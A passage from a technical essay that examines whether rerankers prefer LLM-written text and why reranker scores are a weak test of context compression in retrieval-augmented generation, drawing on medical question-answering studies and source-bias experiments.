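# Reranker preference for LLM-generated text and the evaluation of context compression

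## What a reranker scores, and what compression does to a passage

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages relevant to a question, and a large language model (LLM) answers using those passages as well as what it learned in training. The passages are often long and partly irrelevant, so many systems shorten them first, which is called context compression. One easy way to check the shortened text is with a reranker, a trained model that scores how relevant a passage is to a query and that search systems use to sort results. The reranker scores both the original passages and the compressed text, and if the compressed text scores higher, the developers conclude that compression has made the context more relevant. This conclusion holds only if the score does not depend on who wrote the text or in what style, and there are reasons to doubt that.

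Take a medical question: are there any adults who shouldn't get the meningococcal vaccine? Cho and Lee (2025), in *K-COMP*, a paper on compressing medical text, print a retrieved passage for this question next to several condensations. The passage recommends routine vaccination for most adults who live in, or plan to visit, places where the disease is endemic. For people over 55 it recommends one type of vaccine, the polysaccharide type, because the safety and efficacy of the other type at that age were not yet established. One compressor turned this into a summary which says that the adults who should not receive the vaccine include those aged 55 or older, those in high-risk groups, and those who are pregnant or breastfeeding. Its next sentence recommends the polysaccharide vaccine for the over-55s, which contradicts the first. (The passage does not mention pregnancy. The compressor had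 other passages as input too, and the claim may come from one of them.)

Suppose a reranker scores the passage 0.70 and the summary 0.90. These numbers are invented, but such a result would not be surprising. The summary's first sentence restates the question as a statement and answers it, while the passage mentions people over 55 late and never explicitly identifies who should not get the vaccine. But anyone who acted on that first sentence would tell a sixty-year-old to skip a vaccine that the passage recommends.

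### From query to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023), describes the basic pipeline. The system splits its documents into chunks, uses a model to turn each chunk into a vector, and stores the vectors. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the system fetches the chunks whose vectors are closest. A model used this way is called a dense retriever, or bi-encoder. It is fast because the passage vectors do not depend on the query, so the system can compute them once and store them. Its drawback, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, is that the query and passage interact only at the end, in a single comparison of their vectors.

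The reranker then scores a short list of passages in a second pass that takes more computation. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) describes a typical arrangement. BM25, a formula that scores keyword overlap, supplies perhaps a thousand candidates, the reranker reorders them, and the top ten or fifty go on to the answering stage. A compressor may then shorten these passages before they reach the reader, the language model that answers the question.

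When reranking comes before compression, the reranker scores only source passages, all from the same collection. An evaluation like K-COMP's also has the reranker score the compressor's output against those passages, which is a different task from the one it was trained on.

### What the score predicts

Most rerankers in this literature are cross-encoders. A cross-encoder takes query and passage as one string, with a marker at the start and a separator between the two. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and each vector can draw on every other token in the string. This lets words in the query bear directly on words in the passage. Only the vector of the opening marker, call it z, goes into the score. Dasa Lakshminath and S (2026), in *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge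 Distillation for RAG Reranking*, write the last step as

score(q, d) = σ(w · z + b)

where q is the query, d the passage, and w and b are numbers fixed by training. The function σ either squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 or leaves it as it is.

Everything then depends on the training. Nogueira and Cho started from BERT, a general-purpose language model, and tuned it on queries whose relevant passages human annotators had marked. They minimised the loss

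L = − Σ log s (over relevant passages) − Σ log(1 − s) (over non-relevant passages)

which pushes the score s towards 1 for labelled positives and towards 0 for the rest. It is worth working out what the ideal score would be under this rule. Consider all the training pairs that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose that a share p of them carry the label "relevant". The average loss on those pairs is −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s), which is smallest when s equals p. The best the model can do, then, is to report a frequency: how often a text that looked like this one, beside a query that looked like this one, bore a positive label. The amount of evidence in the passage enters only so far as the annotators' labels, and the features that the model learned to associate with them, track it.

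The labels mostly come from MS MARCO, a set of search-engine queries with annotated web passages. *Generating Synthetic Documents for Cross-Encoder Re-Rankers* (2023) reports that it has about a million queries and about 8.8 million passages, which average 73 words. Nogueira and Cho report one relevant passage per query on average, and they drew their negatives from the top thousand BM25 results. An unlabeled passage that answers the query therefore counts as a negative. Such passages are probably common, since two later test sets over the same collection, with 97 queries in total, have far more relevant passages per query.

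Other recipes compare candidates with one another. *Rank-DistiLLM* (2024) describes a common one, in which each query comes with a single labelled positive and seven "hard negatives", sampled from the top 200 results of a strong retriever. The loss is

L = − log [ exp(s⁺) / Σ exp(s) ]

with s⁺ the score of the positive and the sum running over all eight passages. If every score in the group rises by the same constant, the constant cancels and the loss stays put. So the training fixes the differences between candidates for one query and leaves the general level arbitrary. *Enhancing Retrieval Performance* (2024) says of one popular reranker, bge-reranker-base, that its scores can take any value at all. A score of 0.9 from such a model is not nine tenths of anything.

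Rerankers are still good at ranking passages. On MS MARCO, Nogueira and Cho's model more than doubled BM25's result, from 16.7 to 36.5 on a 100-point measure of how high the first relevant passage ranks. The approach is also used outside web search. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) uses a small cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO to rank physics papers. But the model learned to distinguish one web passage from another. None of these training recipes compares a passage with its own summary, so how a reranker scores the two is a side effect of what it learned for other purposes.

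### Ways of shortening a passage

Some compressors turn the passages into vectors that only a specially adapted reader can use. *EnComp* (2026) calls this soft compression, in contrast to hard compression, which outputs text. A reranker can rescore only text, so this section leaves out soft methods. In *Characterizing Prompt Compression Methods for Long Context Inference*, Jha, Erdogan and colleagues (2024) sort hard methods into token pruning, extractive compression and abstractive compression.

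Token pruning deletes words or pieces of words and leaves the rest in order. The best-known method is *LLMLingua* (2023). According to its successor, *LongLLMLingua* (2023), it uses a small language model to measure how predictable each token is, then removes the most predictable ones on the theory that they carry little information. *LLMLingua-2* (2024) instead uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each word belongs in the shortened text, and keeps the highest-ranked words up to a set budget. The output can be barely readable. In Cho and Lee, LLMLingua's output for the vaccine question begins "Men ine most or are. Althoughss conjug."

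Extractive compression keeps whole sentences or passages word for word. In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) trained an extractive compressor that scores each sentence by the inner product of its vector and the query's, then passes on the top one or two. A reranker that keeps only its top few passages is also an extractive compressor, and Jha and colleagues test it as one.

Abstractive compression is the only one of the three kinds that replaces a passage's wording with new text written by a model. To build RECOMP's abstractive compressor, Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write summaries, kept those that helped a reader model with its task, and trained a much smaller model to imitate them. Cho and Lee used the same method to build the compressor that produced the faulty vaccine summary, and tuned it on their medical data.

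A compressor of any of these kinds may or may not take the query as input. LLMLingua-2 does not, so a system can compress its whole collection in advance. Both RECOMP compressors do. Xu and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 for a "2-sentence summary that could be used to answer the question", with the question printed underneath. A compressor with those instructions can copy the question's wording into its summary, which a reranker then compares with the same question.

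### Four properties of a compressed context

A compressed context is *relevant* if it is about what the query asks. It is *faithful* if the source passages support every claim in it. It is *useful* if the reader answers better with it than without it, or about as well as with the full passages while reading fewer tokens. It is *high-scoring* if a particular reranker gives it a high score. In practice, a high-scoring context may lack any of the other three properties, so the score is not a reliable measure of them.

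In one example from Xu and colleagues, the question was when episode 12 of the second season of a cartoon would come out, and their compressor's summary said the episode was due on Netflix in North America in December 2017. The passages gave that date for the season but no date for the episode. The annotators (the paper's authors) marked the summary as containing enough to answer the question but not faithful. In another example, the question was in which novel Flora Poste goes to live with her relatives, the Starkadders, in Sussex. The summary said that she goes to live with them on their farm there, which is faithful and on topic but leaves out the novel's title.

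In the same hand check, of 30 non-empty summaries, 80 per cent were fully faithful on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 67 per cent on HotpotQA, where an answer needs facts from several documents. Xu and colleagues had trained their compressor for usefulness rather than faithfulness, and its summaries were useful. On Natural Questions, the reader gave the exact answer 37.0 per cent of the time with a summary of about 36 tokens, compared with 39.4 per cent with five full passages totalling 660 tokens and 22.0 per cent with no passages.

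A much larger automatic measurement, in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026), points the same way. Mody had a reader model answer 944 questions from RECOMP-style summaries and cite the summary text for each statement. A second model then checked whether the cited text supported the statement. Citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries and 0.12 against the source sentences behind them. The lower figure does not measure fabrication, because the procedure looks for one source sentence that supports the summary on its own, among ten candidates picked by word overlap, and can miss support that is paraphrased or spread over several sentences. Mody did not calibrate the procedure on human judgements, and the hand check in *RECOMP*, though small and based on other questions, suggests that much of the gap comes from such misses. Even so, checking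 a citation only against the summary does not establish that the source supports the statement.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested 450 configurations of whole pipelines. They found that the components that improve retrieval are not the ones that keep answers faithful to the retrieved text, and that tuning for one of these goals can hurt the other.

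### Source bias, self-preference and the meaning of a higher score

*Source bias* is a ranking model's tendency to place LLM-written text above human-written text of the same meaning and relevance. Strict *self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour text that it or its own family wrote over equally good text by others. An ordinary cross-encoder can show source bias, whether from its training data or another cause, but not strict self-preference, because it outputs a number and writes no text. The distinction is less clear when developers build the reranker from a generative model, as Dasa Lakshminath and S did with Llama 3, because such a reranker could score summaries that another copy of Llama 3 wrote.

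When a reranker puts a condensation above its source, then, there are three ways to read the result:

1. The condensation is better evidence. It has dropped irrelevant material, or brought together facts that were scattered over several passages.
2. It is the same evidence in a form that the reranker scores higher, for instance because an LLM wrote it, or because it is short and repeats the question's wording.
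3. It contains something that the source did not, such as a direct answer where the source had only related facts.

Only the first supports the claim that compression improved the context, and it is a perfectly realistic possibility. When Xu and colleagues picked, with the correct answer in hand, the single sentence that helped the reader most, exact answers rose from 39.4 to 60.2 per cent. No real compressor has the answer to choose by, but the figure shows how much a reader can gain from losing the rest of the text. There is evidence for the third reading as well. When GPT-3.5's summaries did not contain the correct answer, the reader still copied its answer out of them 85 per cent of the time, and Xu and colleagues suspect that summaries written for a question tend to include sentences that only seem to answer it. (The full passages were nearly as misleading, at 81 per cent.)

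The score cannot separate these cases because it depends only on the query, q, and the text being judged, d. Judging faithfulness requires comparing a compressed text with its source, and the source is not an input. Even when the passage and its summary are in the same list of candidates, a cross-encoder scores them separately. In the vaccine example, all three readings could be true at once: the summary leaves out the travel advice, restates the question, and adds a prohibition that the passage contradicts. Each of these could raise the score, and the reranker returns only one number for their combined effect.

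## Two medical question-answering studies that let a reranker choose

*To Generate or to Retrieve?* (Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2024) appears to have started the practice of using a reranker in place of human judges in medical question answering. Its system, MedGENIE, uses PMC-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on medical papers and books, to write background passages for a multiple-choice exam question. A reader model then answers from those passages, without any search or compression. A model of PMC-LLaMA's size can easily invent facts, so Frisoni and colleagues wanted to know how its passages compared with real ones. They considered asking human experts, decided that this would take more money and expertise than they had, and used bge-reranker-large instead. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) still describes this openly available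 cross-encoder as a strong and widely used baseline.

For each question, the reranker scored fifteen texts together. Five were passages generated by PMC-LLaMA, and ten were the chunks that a dense retriever rated closest to the question in MedWiki, a collection of about 294,000 medical articles from Wikipedia. A generated passage came first for 91 per cent of the questions in MedQA (from the US medical licensing exam), 98 per cent in MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams) and 96 per cent in the medical parts of MMLU (a broad test of knowledge).

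A year later, Cho and Lee used the same reranker to evaluate the compressor that produced the faulty vaccine summary, again to avoid the cost of human evaluation. For each question, they sampled ten compressions and pooled them with ten retrieved passages. The reranker ranked a compression first for 77 per cent of the questions in MedQuAD (questions and answers from US government health websites), 73 per cent in MASH-QA (consumer health questions) and 83 per cent in BioASQ (questions written by biomedical experts).

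Elsewhere in the same project, Frisoni and colleagues had five medical professionals compare passages generated by PMC-LLaMA and two other models on 100 questions, and PMC-LLaMA did best. But no one with medical training compared a generated passage with a retrieved one.

### What chance alone would give

These percentages are high partly because the pools held so many generated texts. A reranker choosing at random would rank a generated text first 33 per cent of the time for MedGENIE, where 5 of the 15 texts were generated, and 50 per cent of the time for K-COMP, where 10 of the 20 were. K-COMP's results are therefore 23 to 33 percentage points above chance.

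The two studies are easier to compare on a common scale. Suppose that each generated text is w times as likely to come first as each retrieved passage. With g generated texts and r retrieved passages, a generated text comes first with probability

p = g·w / (g·w + r)

and solving for w gives

w = [p / (1 − p)] · (r / g)

A reranker without any preference would have w = 1.

| Dataset | Pool | Chance level | Generated text first | w |
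|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 5 generated, 10 retrieved | 33% | 91% | 20 |
| MedMCQA | 5 generated, 10 retrieved | 33% | 98% | 98 |
| MMLU (medical) | 5 generated, 10 retrieved | 33% | 96% | 48 |
| MedQuAD | 10 compressed, 10 retrieved | 50% | 77% | 3.3 |
| MASH-QA | 10 compressed, 10 retrieved | 50% | 73% | 2.7 |
| BioASQ | 10 compressed, 10 retrieved | 50% | 83% | 4.9 |

The MedGENIE values are rough because they depend on the few questions where a retrieved chunk won, but the gap between the studies is large. PMC-LLaMA's passages nearly always beat those from Wikipedia, while K-COMP's compressions won more often than not.

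Even 50 per cent may be too low a baseline for K-COMP. Retrieved passages are ordered by similarity to the question, and those near the bottom of the ten seldom have a realistic chance of being ranked first. When Cho and Lee tested readers without compression, they gave them the top five. If only those five have a realistic chance, a random choice would put a compression first 10 times in 15, or 67 per cent of the time. MASH-QA's 73 per cent would then be only six points above chance, and w would drop to 1.7, 1.4 and 2.4 on the three datasets. The same correction would raise MedGENIE's chance level to 50 per cent, still far below its results.

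There is also an error in the other direction, because ten compressions of the same material by the same model probably resemble one another and so are not independent attempts. If all ten were identical, they would count as one entry against ten passages, and the chance level would be 9 per cent. The right baseline for K-COMP depends on how much its samples varied and how quickly the retrieved passages got worse, so the 67 per cent is better read as a warning about the headline figures than as a correction to them. Using one compression per question would have removed half of the difficulty and been closer to practice. A working system usually makes one compression and uses it, while the pool let the best-scoring of ten represent the method.

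Frisoni and colleagues also report that the share of generated passages fell as they looked further down the ranking. Some of that drop is inevitable, because five generated passages cannot fill more than half of the top ten places.

### What the models knew when they wrote

PMC-LLaMA generated three of its five passages from the question and the answer options, and the other two from the question alone. Most of the passages that the reranker ranked first were generated with the options.

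Frisoni and colleagues deleted any phrase in which the model guessed at the answer, but the remaining text can still reveal it. One exam question asks for the location of the centre that generates the respiratory rhythm. PMC-LLaMA's passage begins "Respiratory rhythm generation occurs at the Pre-Botzinger complex", which is the correct option, and then rules out the three wrong options by name. Wikipedia articles could not address the options in this way because they were written without knowledge of the question.

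The same thing happens with case histories, which make up much of MedQA. One training question about a lung autopsy asks for the "most likely pathogenesis" of the findings. PMC-LLaMA wrote that respiratory failure after recent surgery for a broken femur suggests pulmonary embolism as the most likely pathogenesis. An encyclopedia article on embolism describes the disease in general rather than this patient's case, and would contain that phrase only by chance.

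Hiding the options does not remove this advantage. One of the worked examples in the prompt for the two remaining passages pairs a question about which vitamin comes only from animal sources with a passage that opens by restating the question with "Vitamin B12" filled in. The model could therefore copy the pattern of turning the question into a statement.

A reranker is not obviously wrong to reward this. One of the medical experts ranked the respiratory passage above two competitors because it stated the location directly and contrasted it with the alternatives. Readers of search results like direct answers too. But the experts had instructions to weigh factuality along with relevance and brevity, and they knew enough medicine to do so. A cross-encoder would probably give a similar score to a passage that opened just as directly but named the wrong part of the brain.

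K-COMP is a better test in one important respect, because its compressor worked from retrieved passages. The compressor also received the question only with medical terms masked, which limits how much of it could be copied. But masking leaves most of a question intact. The compressor in the earlier example could still have turned the question into a statement with the vaccine's name hidden.

Cho and Lee also train the compressor to name and describe the medical entities in the question before it summarises the passages. If the reranker scored those descriptions along with the summary, it was scoring definitions from the model's own memory as well as content from the sources. A definition of the disease in the question would probably raise the relevance score regardless of how well the model had compressed the passages.

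Another difference is that a compression can combine facts from several passages, while every other candidate in the pool is a single passage. When the answer is scattered across passages, the compression is better evidence than any one of them. It may still be worse than all the passages together, which is what the reader would otherwise get, but the reranker never scored that combination.

Length probably does not explain both results. PMC-LLaMA's passages average just over 200 words, while Frisoni and colleagues cut MedWiki into chunks of at most 1,000 characters, or perhaps 150 words, for their retrieval experiments. If the reranker received the same chunks, it preferred generated passages that were longer than the retrieved ones. In the K-COMP study, it preferred compressions, which were shorter than their sources. In both studies, a language model wrote the preferred texts as complete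 pieces for the question at hand. Neither study added LLM paraphrases of retrieved passages to the pool, which would have helped to separate the effect of wording from that of content. Both also used the same reranker, so the second study provides little evidence about whether other rerankers would show the same preference.

### The reranker's choice and the reader's answers

Both papers also measured how well reader models answered with each kind of text, so we can check the reranker's choice against a more useful measure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Frisoni and colleagues report for two readers, each with about seven billion parameters.

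| Reader and dataset | No context | Retrieved | Generated | Generated minus retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, MedQA | 49.3 | 50.5 | 59.7 | +9.2 |
| Zephyr, MedMCQA | 43.4 | 47.0 | 51.0 | +4.0 |
| Zephyr, MMLU | 60.7 | 66.9 | 66.1 | −0.8 |
| LLaMA-2-chat, MedQA | 36.9 | 37.2 | 52.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaMA-2-chat, MedMCQA | 35.0 | 37.2 | 44.8 | +7.6 |
| LLaMA-2-chat, MMLU | 49.3 | 52.0 | 58.8 | +6.8 |

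In five of the six comparisons, the reader did better with generated text, so the reranker's preference for it mostly matched what helped the reader. The exception is Zephyr on MMLU, where the reader answered 66.1 per cent of questions correctly with generated text and 66.9 per cent with retrieved text. That difference is about 15 questions out of 1,862, too small to favour either kind of text. Zephyr's score with generated text varied by more than that, from 61.9 to 65.1, when Frisoni and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options ten times. Yet the reranker put a generated passage first for 96 per cent of the questions, even though the two kinds of text helped the reader about equally.

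MedQA had the largest gains for both readers, even though its ranking was the least one-sided of the three datasets. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but these don't support using the strength of the reranker's preference as a measure of improvement.

The gains likely come from PMC-LLaMA's training rather than from the relevance of its passages. That training included the training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA, and the passages pass some of what the model learned on to the reader. Both readers gained least on MMLU, which has no training set. A generated passage can help a reader answer correctly even if it is no more relevant, in the search engine's sense, than a textbook passage.

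The published percentages also allow a rough check on whether the reranker could identify the cases where generated text failed to lead the reader to a correct answer. Given all five generated passages, Zephyr got 40.3 per cent of the MedQA questions wrong. The reranker put a retrieved chunk first for only 9 per cent of questions. Even if Zephyr got all of those wrong, a generated passage came first for at least 78 per cent of its errors (31.3 of the 40.3 percentage points). The same calculation gives at least 88 per cent on MMLU and 96 per cent on MedMCQA. Some of these errors surely came from the reader rather than the passages, and the retrieved chunks may have been no better. But ranking a generated passage first clearly did not indicate that the reader would answer correctly.

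An appendix to the same paper tests more directly whether this reranker picks useful text. Frisoni and colleagues built ordinary retrieval pipelines over MedWiki, with and without generated passages mixed in. They gave the reader either the five chunks that the dense retriever ranked highest or five that bge-reranker-large chose from the top ten. They made 36 comparisons, across three readers, three collections and four test sets (one a five-option version of MedQA). Reranking raised accuracy in 26 comparisons and lowered it in 10, with changes from −0.9 to +2.8 points and an average gain of about half a point. The average gain was 0.1 points where the collection held only MedWiki and 0.6 where it also held generated text.

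So the reranker's choices did carry some information about what helps a reader, perhaps more when generated text was available. But many of these differences are within noise, and choosing five chunks out of ten is a weak test, since about half the chosen chunks will often be the same either way. It would be hard to justify replacing human experts with a selector that improves results by half a percentage point.

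Cho and Lee found a sharper disagreement. Their questions call for written rather than multiple-choice answers, so they graded the answers with three automatic measures. BERTScore measures how similar an answer's token vectors are to those of a reference answer. UniEval is a model trained to rate text quality, and G-Eval prompts a large language model to grade the answer. Smaller readers mostly did better with K-COMP's compressions than with raw passages. With GPT-4o as the reader, however, the top five raw passages beat K-COMP on UniEval and G-Eval on all three datasets, but not on BERTScore.

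One plausible reason is that a strong reader can find the relevant sentences by itself, so compression helps it little and may remove a detail it could have used, while a weaker reader gains more from having the clutter removed. The reader is not an input to the reranker's score, so the 73 to 83 per cent would have been the same whether K-COMP helped the reader or hurt it. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) raises a related concern, that running every reader on the same compressed text can distort comparisons between readers.

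These grades are imperfect too, because UniEval and G-Eval are themselves models that favour some styles of answer over others. But they graded the answer, which is what a patient or doctor would read. With the strongest reader model, they gave higher grades to answers based on the passages that the reranker had usually placed second.

### A second opinion on coherence

Frisoni and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of their test, which is that the reranker's preference "could be attributed to coherence rather than factual accuracy". PMC-LLaMA might write smooth paragraphs that contain serious errors, and a chunk cut from a longer article may read worse than a paragraph written to stand alone.

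They then applied RAGAS, a set of measures that use a language model as judge, to 150 MedQA questions that Zephyr answered correctly with either kind of context and 50 that it got wrong with both. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo. *Context recall* is the share of sentences in the correct answer that the judge can attribute to the context. *Context precision* is higher when the useful chunks come first. *Faithfulness*, in RAGAS, is the share of claims in the reader's answer that the context supports. It does not measure whether the context is true to any source.

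Generated text scored higher than retrieved text on every reported metric. On the 150 questions, context recall was 93.4 for generated text against 76.2 for retrieved text, context precision was 87.9 against 48.6, and faithfulness was 59.7 against 23.8. On the 50 questions, context recall was 59.2 against 32.0, and context precision was 55.3 against 29.5.

This is some evidence that the reranker was responding to more than fluency, because it suggests that the generated passages were relevant to the answers and many of the retrieved chunks were not. Zephyr answered those 150 questions correctly when given the retrieved chunks, yet the judge could trace less than a quarter of its claims to them, so Zephyr must often have relied on what it had learned in training. MedWiki also helped little on MedQA, where it raised LLaMA-2-chat's accuracy by 0.3 points. A preference for generated passages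 over chunks like these may be largely deserved, and the 91 per cent reflects the weakness of the retrieved chunks as much as the quality of PMC-LLaMA's writing.

But the follow-up does not settle the question that Frisoni and colleagues raised, because none of the three measures compares the context with medical fact. A passage can get full marks for recall if it names the right option for a false reason, and full marks for faithfulness if it convinces the reader of something untrue that the reader then repeats. PMC-LLaMA also wrote most of its passages with the options in view, so the judge was likely to find the correct option's content in them.

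Frisoni and colleagues sampled only questions where both contexts led to a correct answer or both led to a wrong one. This left out every question where one context helped and the other misled, which is where a fluent but false passage would cause wrong answers. On MedQA, Zephyr's accuracy differed by more than nine points between the two kinds of context, so the two must have led to different outcomes on more than 9% of the questions. Because the judge was a language model, it may also share some of the reranker's preferences, which makes it a weaker check than a human expert.

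### Compression papers since K-COMP

Ranking compressions against their own sources does not seem to be a common way to test a compressor. Compressors are more often judged by how well the reader performs with the compressed text. For example, *EnComp* defines its task as keeping the evidence that the reader needs to answer the question in far fewer tokens. Its extractive compressor handles each retrieved chunk separately and keeps the selected sentences in their original order. A reranker could compare this output with its source without authorship confounding the result, because the compressor adds no words of its own. A higher score would still be ambiguous, since dropping a sentence that qualifies the answer might raise the score as easily as dropping an irrelevant one.

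Other work also brings compression and reranking together. *UniCoRn* (2026) is a benchmark for both, and it cites a piece by the company ZeroEntropy on using its reranker zerank-2 for context compression. When a reranker decides what to keep, using the same reranker to evaluate the result is circular, because it has already selected the text that it scores highly.

The reasoning behind the two medical studies also appears outside compression. *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that stores the contents of tables in two forms, in the original document and in a version where an LLM describes them in words. An LLM-based reranker selects three texts for the answering model. Both versions contain the data, but the version with the LLM's descriptions is the one that reaches the answering model.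 The paper's explanation is that the information there is clearer.

That may well be right, since a table flattened into plain text is hard for anyone to read. The comparison is also cleaner in one way than in either medical study, because the two candidates are supposed to hold the same data. But an LLM's preference for LLM-written prose would produce the same choice, and so would self-preference in the strict sense, if the same model wrote the descriptions and ranked them. Telling these explanations apart would require an equally clear human-written description of the same table in the same pool.

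## Experiments that compare passages with AI rewrites of the same content

Search researchers have run the paraphrase test that both medical studies lacked, though on other collections. They used an LLM to rewrite every passage, mixed the rewrites with the originals, and checked which version a ranking model placed higher.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first reported a preference for the rewrites, which they named source bias, in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They used two collections of text written by people before LLMs became common. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 300 test claims to check against them. NQ320K has about 110,000 texts from Wikipedia and 7,830 questions from Google users. They had Llama 2 rewrite each text with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text", and had ChatGPT do the same for the SciFact abstracts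 only.

The rewriting model received no query, so it could not restate the question or work towards an answer, as PMC-LLaMA and K-COMP's compressor could. Each rewrite kept the relevance label of its original, so if annotators had marked an abstract as evidence for a claim, its rewrite also counted as evidence for that claim.

That step is safe only if rewriting leaves relevance unchanged. To check, Dai and colleagues and some of their coworkers read 50 random sets of query, original and rewrite from each dataset, without knowing which text was the rewrite. By majority vote, they judged the two versions equally relevant in all of the SciFact sets and 98 per cent of the NQ320K sets. They also found the writing equally good in 86 and 90 per cent of the sets, respectively. A sample of 50 could easily miss a problem that affects one text in 50, but it rules out a gap in content as large as the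 one between PMC-LLaMA's passages and Wikipedia's.

### How to read Relative Δ

The experiments mostly use NDCG@k, which scores the top k places of a ranking from 0 to 1. A relevant text in first place earns full credit, and the credit falls with rank r as 1/log₂(1 + r), so second place earns 0.63 and third place 0.50. Dai and colleagues compute NDCG twice for the same mixed ranking, once counting only the originals as relevant and once counting only the rewrites. They then take the difference as a percentage of the average:

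Relative Δ = (NDCG_human − NDCG_LLM) / [½ · (NDCG_human + NDCG_LLM)] × 100%

Negative values favour the LLM's text, and the scale runs from −200% to +200%. A value of −60% sounds enormous, but there is a simple way to translate it for k = 1. Where labels are just "relevant" or "not relevant", NDCG@1 is the share of queries for which a relevant text came first. Let p be the rewrites' share of those relevant first places. The formula then reduces to

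Relative Δ = 2 · (1 − 2p) × 100%

so −60% means that rewrites took 65 per cent of the relevant first places and originals took 35 per cent. Papers also differ in how they define the measure. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) leaves out the ½, which makes every value half as large.

### The first reranker results

Dai and colleagues tested two rerankers on SciFact: MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, and monoT5, which adapts the text-generating model T5 to ranking. Both reordered the top 100 texts BM25 retrieved from the mixed collection. The table shows how often a relevant original or a relevant rewrite came first, and Relative Δ at three depths.

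| Rewriter | Ranking model | Original first | Rewrite first | Δ at NDCG@1 | Δ at NDCG@3 | Δ at NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BM25 alone | 26.7% | 21.0% | +23.9% | +3.8% | +6.8% |
| Llama 2 | MiniLM | 21.3% | 32.7% | −42.2% | −11.0% | −6.8% |
| Llama 2 | monoT5 | 19.7% | 39.7% | −67.3% | −14.2% | −11.0% |
| ChatGPT | BM25 alone | 24.3% | 24.3% | 0.0% | −4.3% | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT | MiniLM | 18.3% | 35.7% | −64.4% | −19.0% | −15.0% |
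| ChatGPT | monoT5 | 21.3% | 39.3% | −59.4% | −15.5% | −13.7% |

In the four reranker rows, when a relevant passage ranked first, it was a rewrite 61 to 67 per cent of the time. Even the smallest of these effects, where a rewrite came first for 98 claims and an original for 64, is unlikely to be chance, since coin tosses would produce a split that uneven about one time in a hundred. The first search stage does not explain the effect either, because BM25 was neutral or favoured the originals at NDCG@1.

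The effect looks much weaker at NDCG@5, but most of the drop comes from how the metric is calculated. Suppose that a passage and its rewrite always fill the first two places. First place scores 1 at either cutoff, while second place scores 0 at NDCG@1 and 0.63 at NDCG@5. If the reranker puts rewrites first 65 per cent of the time, that same preference gives a Relative Δ of −60% at NDCG@1 and about −14% at NDCG@5, which is very close to monoT5's result with ChatGPT's rewrites.

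The relevant figure depends on how the ranking is used. A reader model that gets the top five texts will often receive both versions, so their order makes little difference. The preference fully affects the results when a study counts only which kind of text came first, as both medical studies did.

### Sixteen datasets

*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 16 datasets, with Llama 2 as the only rewriter. Across all 16, Relative Δ at NDCG@1 averaged −32.9% for a MiniLM cross-encoder and −29.2% for monoT5. By the formula above, the LLM rewrites took 58% and 57% of the relevant first places. At NDCG@5, the averages were −16.2% and −11.7%. Replacing BM25 with a stronger first stage, the dense retriever DRAGON, changed the NDCG@1 figures by only about four points.

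The averages hide a great deal of variation, as this selection of results at NDCG@1 shows.

| Dataset | Queries | MiniLM | monoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 6,979 | −26.3% | −7.8% |
| Natural Questions | 3,446 | −61.6% | −33.6% |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | +36.6% | +14.8% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 6,666 | −4.4% | +11.5% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 1,535 | +5.1% | −89.0% |
| SciFact, with new rewrites | 300 | −8.2% | −38.2% |
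| Touché-2020 (arguments) | 49 | −127.3% | −66.4% |

MiniLM favoured the LLM's text on 14 of the 16 datasets and monoT5 on 13. Both favoured the human text on HotpotQA, one of the largest, possibly because its questions share wording with the original passages, which annotators were looking at when they wrote them. BM25, which only matches words, also favoured the originals there. On Climate-FEVER the two rerankers had opposite preferences for the same rewrites and queries. A result for one reranker on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another reranker, or about the same reranker on another dataset.

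SciFact is the most instructive row because it repeats the first experiment with a slightly different rewriting prompt. MiniLM went from −42.2% to −8.2%, and monoT5 from −67.3% to −38.2%. *Cocktail* describes these as slight discrepancies, but for MiniLM most of the effect disappeared. Some of the change may be noise. MiniLM ranked a relevant passage first for some 165 claims, and the rewrites' lead among them fell from 34 to about 7. With that many claims, chance alone typically moves the lead by about 13. The rest of the change presumably comes from how Llama 2 phrased its new versions.

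Two other details of the benchmark make its results harder to interpret. For four collections, including MS MARCO and HotpotQA, Dai, Liu and colleagues generated several sets of rewrites, then used BERT to filter and merge them to make the benchmark harder. A neural model therefore helped select the texts that other neural models would rank, and it is hard to know how this affected the results. Llama 2 also refused to rewrite some texts, most often Touché's contentious arguments, and in those cases the "LLM" version is an exact copy of the original. A reranker must give both copies the same score, so their order depends on how the software breaks ties.

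Annotators judged 20 sets from each dataset and again found the two versions equally relevant in nearly all cases, 96 per cent on average. But equally relevant texts can still differ in content, as some of the benchmark's examples show. In one, a forum user asks whether to write "is" or "are" after "the rest of the staff". Llama 2 corrects the sentences to "are", which removes the question. In another, a writer on tax offers the acronym CORN for the rules on business expenses, and the rewrite changes it to CLEAR. Both rewrites stay on topic, but a compressor that made changes like these would be unfaithful.

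### Newer paired tests

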